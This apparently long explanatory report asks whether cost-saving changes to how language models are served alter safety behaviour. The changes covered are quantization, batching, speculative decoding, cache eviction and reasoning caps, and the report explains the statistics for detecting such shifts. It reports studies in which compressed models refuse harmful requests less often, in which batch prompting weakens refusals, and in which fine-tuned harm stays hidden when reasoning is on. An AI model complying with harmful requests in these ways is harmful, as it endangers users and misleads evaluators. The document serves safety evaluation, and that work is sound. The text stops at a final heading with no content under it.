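# Inference cost optimization and unobserved changes in AI behaviour: is it a safety concern?

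## How a model is served and where providers cut the cost

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers. A large language model, the kind behind chat assistants and coding agents, consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. To serve the model, a provider needs chips and software, and has to decide how many bits to use for each weight, how many users share a chip, how long the model may think, and what standing instructions go before the user's message. These choices make up the serving configuration. The provider can change it at any time, usually to make answers cheaper or faster, and a customer who uses the model over the internet sees only the text that comes back.

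Some researchers argue that cost-saving changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody has checked. A model that declined a dangerous request during testing might comply with it after a change made only to save memory. Others regard the differences as ordinary engineering variance, small compared with the models' own randomness. To judge between these views, readers need to know something about how a model turns a prompt into an answer and why providers keep looking for cheaper ways to do it.

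Providers cut the cost of serving models mostly because chips are scarce. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The institute called its figures highly uncertain, partly because published token counts do not show the size of the models behind them. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that supply grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, for the long, many-step tasks of AI agents, but this is still well below tenfold.

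Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that customer demand exceeds its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Money seems to limit the company less, since it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion. But more efficient serving still helps, because Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and can use the freed chips to serve other customers or train models.

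A provider short of chips can also raise prices or ration access. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that Anthropic began throttling its tools at busy times in March 2026. Customers notice price rises and limits at once, but they are much less likely to notice that a provider has switched to a cheaper way of computing the answer.

### Reading the prompt

Epoch AI calculated the cost of a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, slightly larger than the average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Its example uses a rack of 72 Nvidia chips to serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Much of the input in such a request may not come from the user. The provider puts its system prompt (the standing instructions) first, then any earlier turns of the conversation.

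The server splits all this text into tokens and runs them through the model together, a stage called prefill. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they draw from it. The server stores both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every word of the answer. Prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, so their speed determines how long it takes. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, prefill for this request takes about one millisecond of the whole rack's time.

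Prefix caching lets a server reuse its earlier computation for text it has already processed. Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *GAUSS*, a simulator of serving capacity from Microsoft, observe that in busy periods most requests reuse a large shared system prompt whose keys and values are already in the cache. Within a conversation, the server can also keep the history and process only the new tokens, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes. In chunked prefill, the server splits a long prompt into pieces and processes each piece alongside the answers it is generating for other users, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

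### Writing the answer

After prefill the model writes one token at a time, a stage known as decoding. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the server takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities (sampling), often after discarding the least likely candidates.

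Each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Over all the steps, the model and its settings determine the probability of every possible answer to a given prompt. These probabilities form the output distribution, which a cost-saving change may or may not alter.

Decoding is expensive because of the reading it requires. For every token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again, 500 gigabytes of them in Epoch AI's example, along with the user's whole cache. Batching spreads that cost by processing several users' requests together. Fetching the weights for a 1,000-token answer takes the rack 868 milliseconds regardless of how many users share it, and each user's cache adds only about half a millisecond. With 100 users, each answer therefore costs about nine milliseconds of decoding time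 on the rack; with 800 users, it costs less than two. Past roughly 870 users arithmetic becomes the limit, and larger batches stop paying. (Real racks do worse than this. After fitting its model to benchmark runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.)

Answers vary a lot in length, so modern servers use continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves and a waiting one joins after any token step. *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes how the batch then changes shape from one step to the next. The shape of the computation behind one user's answer therefore depends on what other users are sending, and because chips round as they add, that shape can alter the last digits of a score.

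Quantization reduces the number of bytes to fetch. *Efficient Large Language Models* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as converting a model's weights, its intermediate results or both from a high-precision format to a low-precision one, which means rounding each number to the nearest value the smaller format can hold. The 500 gigabytes above is the size at four bits per weight. At 16 bits, the same trillion weights would fill 2,000 gigabytes, and reading them at each decoding step would take nearly four times as long. The survey also covers pruning, which removes weights, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Both in effect give the provider a new model.

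The cache also needs memory, about 280 megabytes for this request at one byte per value. A prompt of 128,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily reach, needs sixteen times as much. Long prompts also take more computation in prefill. With both effects combined, Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips (a recent Nvidia generation) sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000.

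Some remedies change only where the cache is stored. Paged memory divides it into fixed-size blocks to waste less space, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, notes that long conversations lead providers to move parts of it to slower memory or disks. Other remedies shrink the cache itself. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) names three: quantization of the stored keys and values; pruning (also called eviction), which discards the entries of tokens that seem unimportant; and merging, which combines several entries into one.

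Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates a threefold gain for decoding at a fixed batch size, or 1.6 to 2 times for the whole request, and thinks most major providers probably use the technique. When the server samples at a temperature above zero, the strict version of the method decides what counts as a match by a probability rule that preserves the large model's distribution, while looser versions accept near misses to save more time.

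A provider can also reduce cost by having the model generate fewer tokens. Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the visible answer, and each token requires a decoding step and takes up cache space. In *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that cache use varied between 3% and 70% in extreme cases when they served such models, while ordinary models typically stayed below 3%. They also tested token caps from 500 to 20,000. A cap of 4,096 to 8,192 was enough for good results on most of their test sets, and on two of the sets accuracy fell as the cap rose. Such findings give providers a defensible reason to lower the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

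Finally, a router assigns each request to a model or group of servers. Sending easy questions to a smaller model saves money at every step described so far, provided the router identifies them correctly. Epoch AI expects a chip shortage to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models in any case.

### Exact, approximate and faulty changes

Engineers intend some of these savings to leave the output distribution exactly as it was. With others they accept that it will move.

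| Change | What the provider saves | Output distribution, by design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batching | Repeated reading of the weights | Unchanged |
| Prefix caching | Repeated prefill of the same text | Unchanged |
| Chunked prefill | Idle arithmetic capacity | Unchanged |
| Paging or moving the cache | Fast memory | Unchanged |
| Strict speculative decoding | Passes through the large model | Unchanged |
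| Quantization of weights or cache | Memory and reading time | Approximated |
| Cache eviction or merging | Memory and reading time | Approximated |
| Lower reasoning effort | Decoding steps and cache | Approximated |
| Routing to a smaller model | Cost at every step | Replaced by another model's |

Exact methods leave a model's scores mathematically unchanged. In theory, each user's scores in a batch depend only on that user's tokens, and a key that the server stored an hour ago equals the one it would compute now. An exact method can therefore be tested by comparing its scores with those from a plain, unoptimized run. The scores should agree except for rounding, and any larger gap points to a bug.

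Nothing comparable exists for quantization, eviction or shorter reasoning. Engineers expect these techniques to change the model's output, and someone has to decide how large a change is acceptable and on which prompts. Li and colleagues judged the techniques by speed, memory and accuracy on mathematics and science questions. Those measures suit a study of serving performance, but none of the questions tests whether a model still declines a harmful request.

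An implementation fault is an unintended change. A server might apply the wrong temperature, a compiler bug might drop the most probable token, or a router might send requests to machines meant for another job. Anthropic traced a period of worse answers from Claude in August and September 2025 to faults like these. They can arise as easily in an exact method as in an approximate one. A user who receives one odd answer can't tell whether it came from a bug, four-bit rounding, or an unlucky draw at the sampling step.

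### What a model's name leaves open

A name such as Kimi K2.6 identifies at most a set of weights. It does not specify the chips, the number format, the engine (the software that schedules requests and runs the model) or the reasoning effort. Each company that hosts an open model makes these choices for itself. Li and colleagues ran their models on two engines, tried four formats for quantizing the weights of some of them and varied the token limit forty-fold. A company could sell any of these configurations under the original model's name.

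Providers of closed models can also vary how they serve them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's filing describes computing spread across four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, with no breakdown among them. Each family needs its own low-level software, so a single Claude model may well run in several configurations on the same day. The filing does not establish that the model's answers differ between configurations.

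A provider can also adopt a new cost-saving technique without changing the model's version number. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) surveys the many techniques for managing the KV cache that work during serving, without retraining the model or changing its architecture. A provider could turn one of these on when traffic peaks and off again at night. A developer who tests a model's safety in March tests its weights in one serving configuration, and by June that configuration may have changed while the model's name stayed the same.

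## The two arguments and how to test between them

Suppose a developer found in March that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, then changed how it serves the model. People who worry about such changes think nobody can still rely on the March figure. Their opponents expect that a new test would give much the same figure, and that the effort of retesting would do more good elsewhere.

### The argument for concern

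The worry breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Changes to the serving configuration alter a model's outputs.
2. Some of these changes alter safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request.
3. The checks that engineers routinely run after a change can miss this.
4. Claims that a model is safe rest on tests of a particular configuration.
5. So a serving change can void a safety claim without anyone noticing.

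Few engineers would dispute the first premise, and the second requires only that some changes have this effect. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, independent researcher Kadadekar (2026) tested the third directly, scoring 51 combinations of model and number format for text quality and refusals. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten points and in the worst case by 68. An engineer who checked quality first, and ran safety tests only on models that looked damaged, could have approved all nine. The largest of these models has about seven billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K2.6, so the size of the losses may not carry over. But the premise is only that routine checks can miss a loss of safety, and nine cases are enough to show that.

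An experiment on reasoning effort supports the fourth premise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to safety questions looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A model could therefore pass its tests at the default reasoning effort and behave worse at a cheaper setting. Because Kaplan caused the damage by training, the experiment is not evidence that cheap serving creates such problems, but it does show that a setting providers adjust for cost can determine whether an existing problem appears in the answers.

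The word "void" in the conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the March test no longer supports a claim about the June service, because nobody has tested that service. The fourth premise is almost enough to establish this. On the strong reading, the claim has become false, and the model now complies with requests it used to refuse. Whether that is true depends on how much a particular change affected the model's refusals, and most of the disagreement is about this.

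### The argument for ordinary variance

The opposing argument is a reconstruction that combines points from engineers who study accuracy with Kadadekar's own research on batching. None of these authors states the whole argument, and the engineers make no claim about refusals.

1. A model's outputs vary anyway, even when nobody has touched the configuration.
2. The shifts that cost-saving changes cause are small and have no consistent direction.
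3. Normal release checks catch the large ones.
4. Other changes, such as further training, affect behaviour more.
5. So repeating every safety test after every serving change wastes safety effort.

The first step is well supported. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same benchmark twice on a Llama model with eight billion weights at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the scores changed between the runs. The researchers, who work at Amazon, trace such changes to rounding and call the errors harmless. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use this variation to set an accuracy standard. They call a compressed model "for all practical purposes, lossless" if it stays within the original's run-to-run variation. They also define a stricter standard, which requires the two models' next-token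 probabilities to overlap by 99%. Their compressed models met the accuracy standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight but needed five to six for the stricter one. A provider that checks only accuracy can therefore compress a model well past the point where its outputs closely match the original's.

For the second step, a defender can cite Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), which varied the batch size for 15 models. In total, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so on balance the models became slightly more cautious. However, a provider serves one model at a time, and a change with no consistent direction across models can still have a clear direction within each. If one model becomes more cautious and another less cautious, the average across both does not make the second any safer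 for its users.

The third step depends on what the release checks measure, and it holds for a provider whose checks include refusals. Kübler and colleagues can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points, but in six of Kadadekar's nine cases the quality score had not fallen at all, so even a very sensitive check of that score would not have flagged them.

As for the fourth, Kaplan's experiment shows how strongly further training can change a model, and Kadadekar reports that batching matters much less than quantization. But quantization is also a serving change, so this comparison supports the opposing argument only for batching. Kadadekar recommends exact-stack testing (running the safety tests on the configuration that will serve users) in order of likely risk, starting with quantization, then batching, then unusual mixes of requests. Someone who accepts the argument for concern can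 still agree that retesting everything would be wasteful.

### Random variation and real shifts

Under ordinary variance, answers differ from run to run, but the probability of each kind of answer stays the same. The model refuses prompt x with probability r_A(x) in configuration A and r_B(x) in configuration B. If r_A(x) = r_B(x) for every prompt, any differences in refusals between the two configurations are due to chance. In a systematic shift, r_B(x) differs from r_A(x) for at least some prompts.

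Chance alone can produce many differences between two test runs. If a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful prompts with a probability of 99%, two runs of the same configuration will disagree about a given prompt with a probability of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. That makes about 20 disagreements, on average ten in each direction. Ten new unsafe answers after a change are therefore not unusual by themselves.

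The obvious remedy is to run the old configuration twice, as Kaplan (2026) did for every prompt in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. The difference between the two runs should average zero, and its spread shows how large a difference must be to stand out from noise. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the unmodified model agreed on only 31 of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, so a compressed model that disagreed with the original on nine of the 40 would have been indistinguishable from a rerun.

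A systematic shift in behaviour can leave the average unchanged. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that skip some of their layers for some tokens to save computation. Skipping substantially changed the models' safety behaviour, but it moved them towards refusal on some prompts and towards compliance on others. Such a model might, for example, become stricter about weapons and laxer about fraud, while its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

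The provider knows that it changed the configuration, but it may never have measured refusals afterwards. A customer receives the altered answers but doesn't know that anything changed. A regulator typically sees only what the provider reports, and the report may describe the March configuration. Kaplan points out in the study of drift that outside evaluators of closed models cannot inspect the models' internals, so they have to ask questions and judge the replies. A change can therefore be unobserved in the sense that matters for the argument even when dozens of engineers know about it.

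### Flips behind a steady average

A flip is a change of label on the same prompt between two configurations, for example from refusal to compliance or from a right answer to a wrong one. An average can hide many flips. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers models that judge other models' answers. When one of these judges, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 16-bit to four-bit weights, its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points, but it changed 6.37% of its decisions. Ninety-four decisions went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right.

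*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) described the pattern and explained why the two directions tend to cancel. Compression slightly disturbs the probabilities, which matters most where the model's two most probable answers were nearly tied. Near-ties are more common on questions the model gets wrong. When the researchers compressed a 70-billion-weight Llama model to four bits per weight, 5% of its right answers to a multiple-choice exam changed, against 13% of its wrong ones. A right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance, or somewhat better, of becoming right. Because a larger share of the wrong answers change, the gains and losses come out about equal.

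The pattern is common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, went through published results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and a test. In 145 of them, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right.

Dutta and colleagues concluded that engineers should count flips as well as accuracy. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when nobody has optimized anything, and that their number is a poor guide to damage. In their own results, the balance between improved and worsened answers distinguished the damaged configuration from the undamaged one better than the total number of flips did. They put 25,282 questions to the Llama model, and a plain rerun flipped about 330 scores. An eight-bit version flipped about 2,200, split almost evenly between better and worse. Using eight bits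 for the KV cache and the computations that read it produced a similar total, but roughly 1,240 answers got worse and 1,040 got better. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and chance would produce a fall that large less than once in 50,000 tries.

That settles the question for average accuracy. But the eight-bit version flipped more than six times as many scores as the rerun, so its changes on individual questions are not quite ordinary variance, even though the gains and losses cancelled. Whether they are acceptable depends on which questions changed. On an exam, one wrong answer counts as much as another, but a new willingness to explain nerve agents adds more risk than a new refusal to explain lock-picking removes.

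Refusals also have less room for cancellation than exam answers. A model that refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts has only ten unsafe answers that could improve, and 990 safe ones that could get worse. Any change that flips more than 20 of the labels must therefore lower the refusal rate. (There is a trap here for testers. If they keep only the prompts that the old configuration refused, then every flip they find will be towards compliance, and even a rerun of the old configuration will look dangerous.)

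### How many prompts a test needs

Small falls in refusals are hard to detect. Suppose a tester wants to notice a fall from 99.0% to 98.5%, which would increase the number of unsafe answers by half. The usual requirements are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the tester uses a separate set of prompts for each configuration, the number per configuration is

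n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.985 × 0.015) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level (two-sided) and 80% power. Safety test sets are often much smaller. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests in the drift study. With 100 prompts per configuration, the refusal rate would have to drop from 99% to roughly 90% before the tester had an 80% chance of noticing.

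A perfect score on a small test set doesn't rule out a low rate of unsafe answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent prompts is (1 − p)^500, which is 5% when p is about 0.6%. So a model with no failures in 500 prompts may still fail on about six in every thousand, and a tester who wants to rule out a rise from one in a thousand to three in a thousand needs a much larger set.

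Putting the same prompts to both configurations helps a great deal. Each prompt then lands in one of four cells, as in this invented example with 1,000 prompts:

| | New configuration refuses | New configuration complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old configuration refuses | 982 | 8 |
| Old configuration complies | 2 | 8 |

Refusals have fallen from 99.0% to 98.4%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data that Kübler and colleagues adapted to language models, ignores the 990 prompts on which the configurations agree and tests whether the ten flips, eight unsafe and two safe, could plausibly be due to chance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), so the result is weak evidence. With 2,000 prompts and the same proportions, there would be 16 unsafe flips and four safe ones, and a split at least that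 uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Comparing the two refusal rates over those 2,000 prompts without pairing would give a p-value of about 0.09.

(Kübler and colleagues count only imbalances towards the worse, which halves these probabilities. That is reasonable for a test whose sole purpose is to catch degradation, provided the engineers choose it before they see the results.)

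Pairing also cancels noise that affects both configurations equally. *SafeStart* (2026) is about saving computation by activating fewer of a model's specialized sub-networks. Attacks on the unmodified model succeeded 53.8%, 49.6% or 39.0% of the time, depending only on the random seed. A tester who used different seeds before and after a change could have reported a 15-point effect even if the change did nothing. When each comparison used the same seed for both configurations, the measured changes agreed.

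Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. For the same half-point fall, if 0.75% of prompts flip towards compliance and 0.25% towards refusal, a paired test needs about 3,100 prompts instead of two sets of 7,700. A tester can also collect several answers to each prompt and average them. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably find from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) suggests that this will usually help, because the randomness of the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does.

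That smallest difference is called the minimum detectable effect, and a null result means little without it. Kadadekar also tested whether the mix of requests in a batch affects refusals and found no overall effect, with a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points. For a model that refused 99% of harmful requests, unsafe answers could have risen from 1% to more than 5% of those requests without the test reliably detecting it, so the result does not show that the mix of requests is harmless. In the same experiment, 28 of the 31 flips were towards compliance. Kadadekar considers this too few flips to act on but worth monitoring, which seems right.

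### Showing that nothing has changed

A test for a difference assumes that the configurations are the same unless there is strong evidence that they differ, so with little data it can miss even a large difference. To show that a change is harmless, a provider has to start from the opposite assumption and use equivalence testing. The provider first declares a margin, the largest change it would accept, and then has to show that the true change lies inside it. The common procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a fall larger than the margin and one against a rise larger than the margin. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the change fits within the margin.

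Four invented results for a margin of half a point show how the two kinds of test can come apart:

| 90% interval for the change in refusals (points) | Fall detected? | Equivalence shown? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2.0 to +1.0 | No | No |
| −0.3 to +0.2 | No | Yes |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.4 to −0.7 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the test found no significant difference, but refusals may still have fallen by two points. In the third row, refusals fell, but by less than the provider had said it would tolerate.

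Kaplan applied the method to quality, with a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale fixed before the experiment. Over 220 prompts, a four-bit model met this standard for equivalence to the original and a three-bit model did not. The three-bit model's losses also varied by subject, from 0.1 points on simple arithmetic to 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so a provider needs to test equivalence on the kind of prompt it cares about. Kaplan did not include refusal among the subjects.

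Published claims of equivalence seldom meet this standard. Singh audited 16 of them, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and not one had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, only unsupported. One of his own experiments shows how much data the support would take. Two four-bit versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 17.66% of the answers had flipped in one direction or the other. Singh calculates the number of questions needed to show equivalence within a margin m as

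n = ((1.645 + 0.84) × √d / m)²

where d is the share of answers that flip. For a margin of two points this gives 2,730 questions. Even that is too low, because with no true difference at all the formula yields a power of only about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended 80%, and the requirement rises to about 3,800. For a refusal test in which 1% of labels flip, the corrected formula requires about 3,400 prompts for a margin of half a point. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

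The choice of test determines whether a lack of data helps or hurts the provider. If the test looks for a difference, the provider benefits from running few prompts, since a small test rarely detects one. If the provider has to show equivalence instead, a small test leaves the confidence interval too wide to support the claim.

Researchers can run equivalence tests on safety as well as on accuracy, and some results favour the ordinary-variance view. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), Kadadekar compared safety scores across several configurations, using a margin of three points. Switching from one 16-bit number format to another changed 36% to 53% of the output bytes, yet every safety score stayed within the margin. But three points is a generous margin for a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, because its unsafe answers could quadruple from 1% to 4% and the configuration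 could still pass.

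## Batching and speculative decoding

Engineers design batching and speculative decoding to leave a model's output distribution unchanged, so these methods offer the strongest case for the view that the changes in behaviour are ordinary variance. Both methods still change the text of some answers. Chips round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order depends on how a server groups its work.

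### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. Suppose a format keeps three digits, and a chip has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If the chip adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The 16-bit formats common in AI keep only about two or three digits, although chips usually carry more while they are adding.

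A chip has many cores that work in parallel. When a batch is large, each core can take one user's whole sum and add it from left to right. When a batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the results. In the example, one core might hold the 1,000 while another adds the two 4s. The total then changes from 1,000 to 1,010 because fewer people are using the server.

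*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the variation in answers to changes in how many requests the server is handling, rather than to parallel cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same result every time, and a server that receives the same requests in the same batches returns the same answers. But users can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so to them the answers seem to vary at random. The content of other users' messages does not affect the answer.

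Prefix caching and chunked prefill can have a similar effect, because they also change how a server divides up the sums. Suppose a server processes a prompt's keys and values in blocks of 32 tokens. A prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the server has already cached 80 of those tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, so the same numbers go into five partial sums instead of four.

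Rounding differences usually change only the last digits of a score, and the model picks the same token unless the top candidates are nearly tied. If two tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.99 and rounding swaps them, a server running at temperature zero picks the other token, and the rest of the answer follows from it. At a temperature of 1, if these are the only two candidates, the swap lowers the first token's probability from 50.25% to 49.75%, a change too small to notice amid the randomness of sampling. Testers often choose temperature zero to remove randomness, but rounding has its most visible effect at that setting.

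He and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, letting each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City". Both are true, which is typical of a near-tie, where the model gives two acceptable continuations almost equal probability.

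Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and type of chips can also change answers at temperature zero, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive. A small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and possibly a different answer.

### The price of repeatable answers

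A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. It is batch-invariant if it adds each user's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For most operations, engineers can achieve this by dividing the work the same way for every batch size. Attention, the operation that reads the KV cache, needs more care because a conventional kernel might divide a cache of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 under one load and into a different number of parts under another. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts, so the same cache always becomes, for example, three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232.

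When He and colleagues switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary software. Much of the slowdown came from unoptimized attention code. For matrix multiplication alone, the performance loss was about 20%.

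A provider that is short of chips will be reluctant to give up that much capacity, but it can. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular open-source engine, adopted the approach within weeks. The rival engine vLLM has a setting for it, though *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by the engineer monishver11, reports a failure on Nvidia's L4 chips. Even when the setting works, it doesn't guarantee the same answer on another kind of chip or another version of the software.

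Batch invariance makes a model easier to test, but it does not make the model safer. A model that was almost equally likely to refuse or comply with a harmful request will give the same answer every time, and that answer may be the unsafe one. However, testers can find the unsafe answer and know that users on the same system would get it too.

### Batching and refusals

None of this research measured refusals. Kadadekar's May 2026 study of batching did, in four experiments at temperature zero. Kadadekar first ran three small models, with one to three billion weights, in batches of up to 32 requests. Some prompts tested safety, mostly by asking for something harmful, and others tested knowledge and reasoning. Batching flipped the labels on 0.51% of responses to the safety prompts but only 0.14% of the others, so it seemed to disturb refusals in particular.

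Most of those flips were scoring errors. An automatic scorer sometimes counted a reworded refusal as a flip, and when a reviewer read 63 of the candidate flips, only 17 were genuine changes of behaviour. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16% of labels. That is close to the 0.14% for ordinary questions, so faulty scoring may explain most of the original gap. After an earlier correction to the scorer, 26 flips were towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time.

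In the second experiment Kadadekar widened the comparison to 15 models, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as the others. On balance the safety flips went towards refusal, which defenders of the ordinary-variance view can cite. But flip rates varied between models, from zero to 2.39%. The kind of safety training a model had received did not help predict its rate, whereas how often batching changed the wording of its answers at all was a much better predictor (a correlation of 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97). Providers can therefore use changes in wording as a simple first check, since a program can compare two texts without judging whether either is safe.

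The 2.39% figure also comes from automatic scoring. If the share of false flips was the same as in the first experiment, the true rate for the most fragile model would be about 0.6%. If most of those flips were towards compliance, that would still be a large increase for a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests. The totals for all 15 models don't show which way this model's flips went.

The third experiment tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but 28 of the 31 flips were towards compliance. Chance is unlikely to produce that imbalance if the flips are independent, but they may not be. They are pooled from three conditions, and if the same few prompts flipped in each, they are much weaker evidence than 31 separate cases would be. Thinking Machines Lab's account also gives no reason to expect the content of other people's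 requests to matter. However, Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had run together, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

Kadadekar's fourth experiment is the most informative about the cause. It reran 55 prompts whose labels had flipped in the first experiment, this time on an Nvidia H100 chip. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 of the labels flipped again, all on safety prompts. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels flipped and every answer stayed the same, character for character. So on this system the order of additions caused the flips. The other 33 labels did not flip again even with ordinary kernels. A prompt that is unstable on one system may be stable on another, which is one reason Kadadekar recommends testing the exact system that will serve users.

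For small models, batching behaves much as the ordinary-variance argument predicts. Real flips are rare, they don't consistently make models less safe, and a provider can remove them if it accepts slower service. But the evidence is limited, even with four experiments. This is a workshop paper, and the correction from 0.51% to 0.16% rests on one reviewer's judgement. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models, models that run across several chips, or temperatures above zero, all of which are normal in a commercial service. The Feynman experiment shows that batching changes the wording of a 235-billion-weight model's answers, but not whether it ever changes a refusal.

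### Several questions in one prompt

Batch prompting differs from server batching in that it puts several inputs in the same prompt. A business that wants to classify 10,000 customer comments can put ten in each prompt, so that it pays for the instructions 1,000 times instead of 10,000. Because the comments share one context, each can affect how the model classifies the others. Server batching keeps requests separate, so each user's keys and values affect only that user's answer.

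This difference matters for safety. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that refusals can become much less reliable under batch prompting, in leading commercial models as well as small open ones. Further training on batch prompts almost eliminated the problem in the two open models they tried it on.

These results support the wider argument for concern, because testing a model's safety one question at a time provides little evidence about a product that bundles questions to save money. The customer usually decides to bundle questions, and the provider may never have tested the format the customer chose. The results don't count against server batching, which doesn't change the model's input.

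### How speculative decoding keeps the distribution the same

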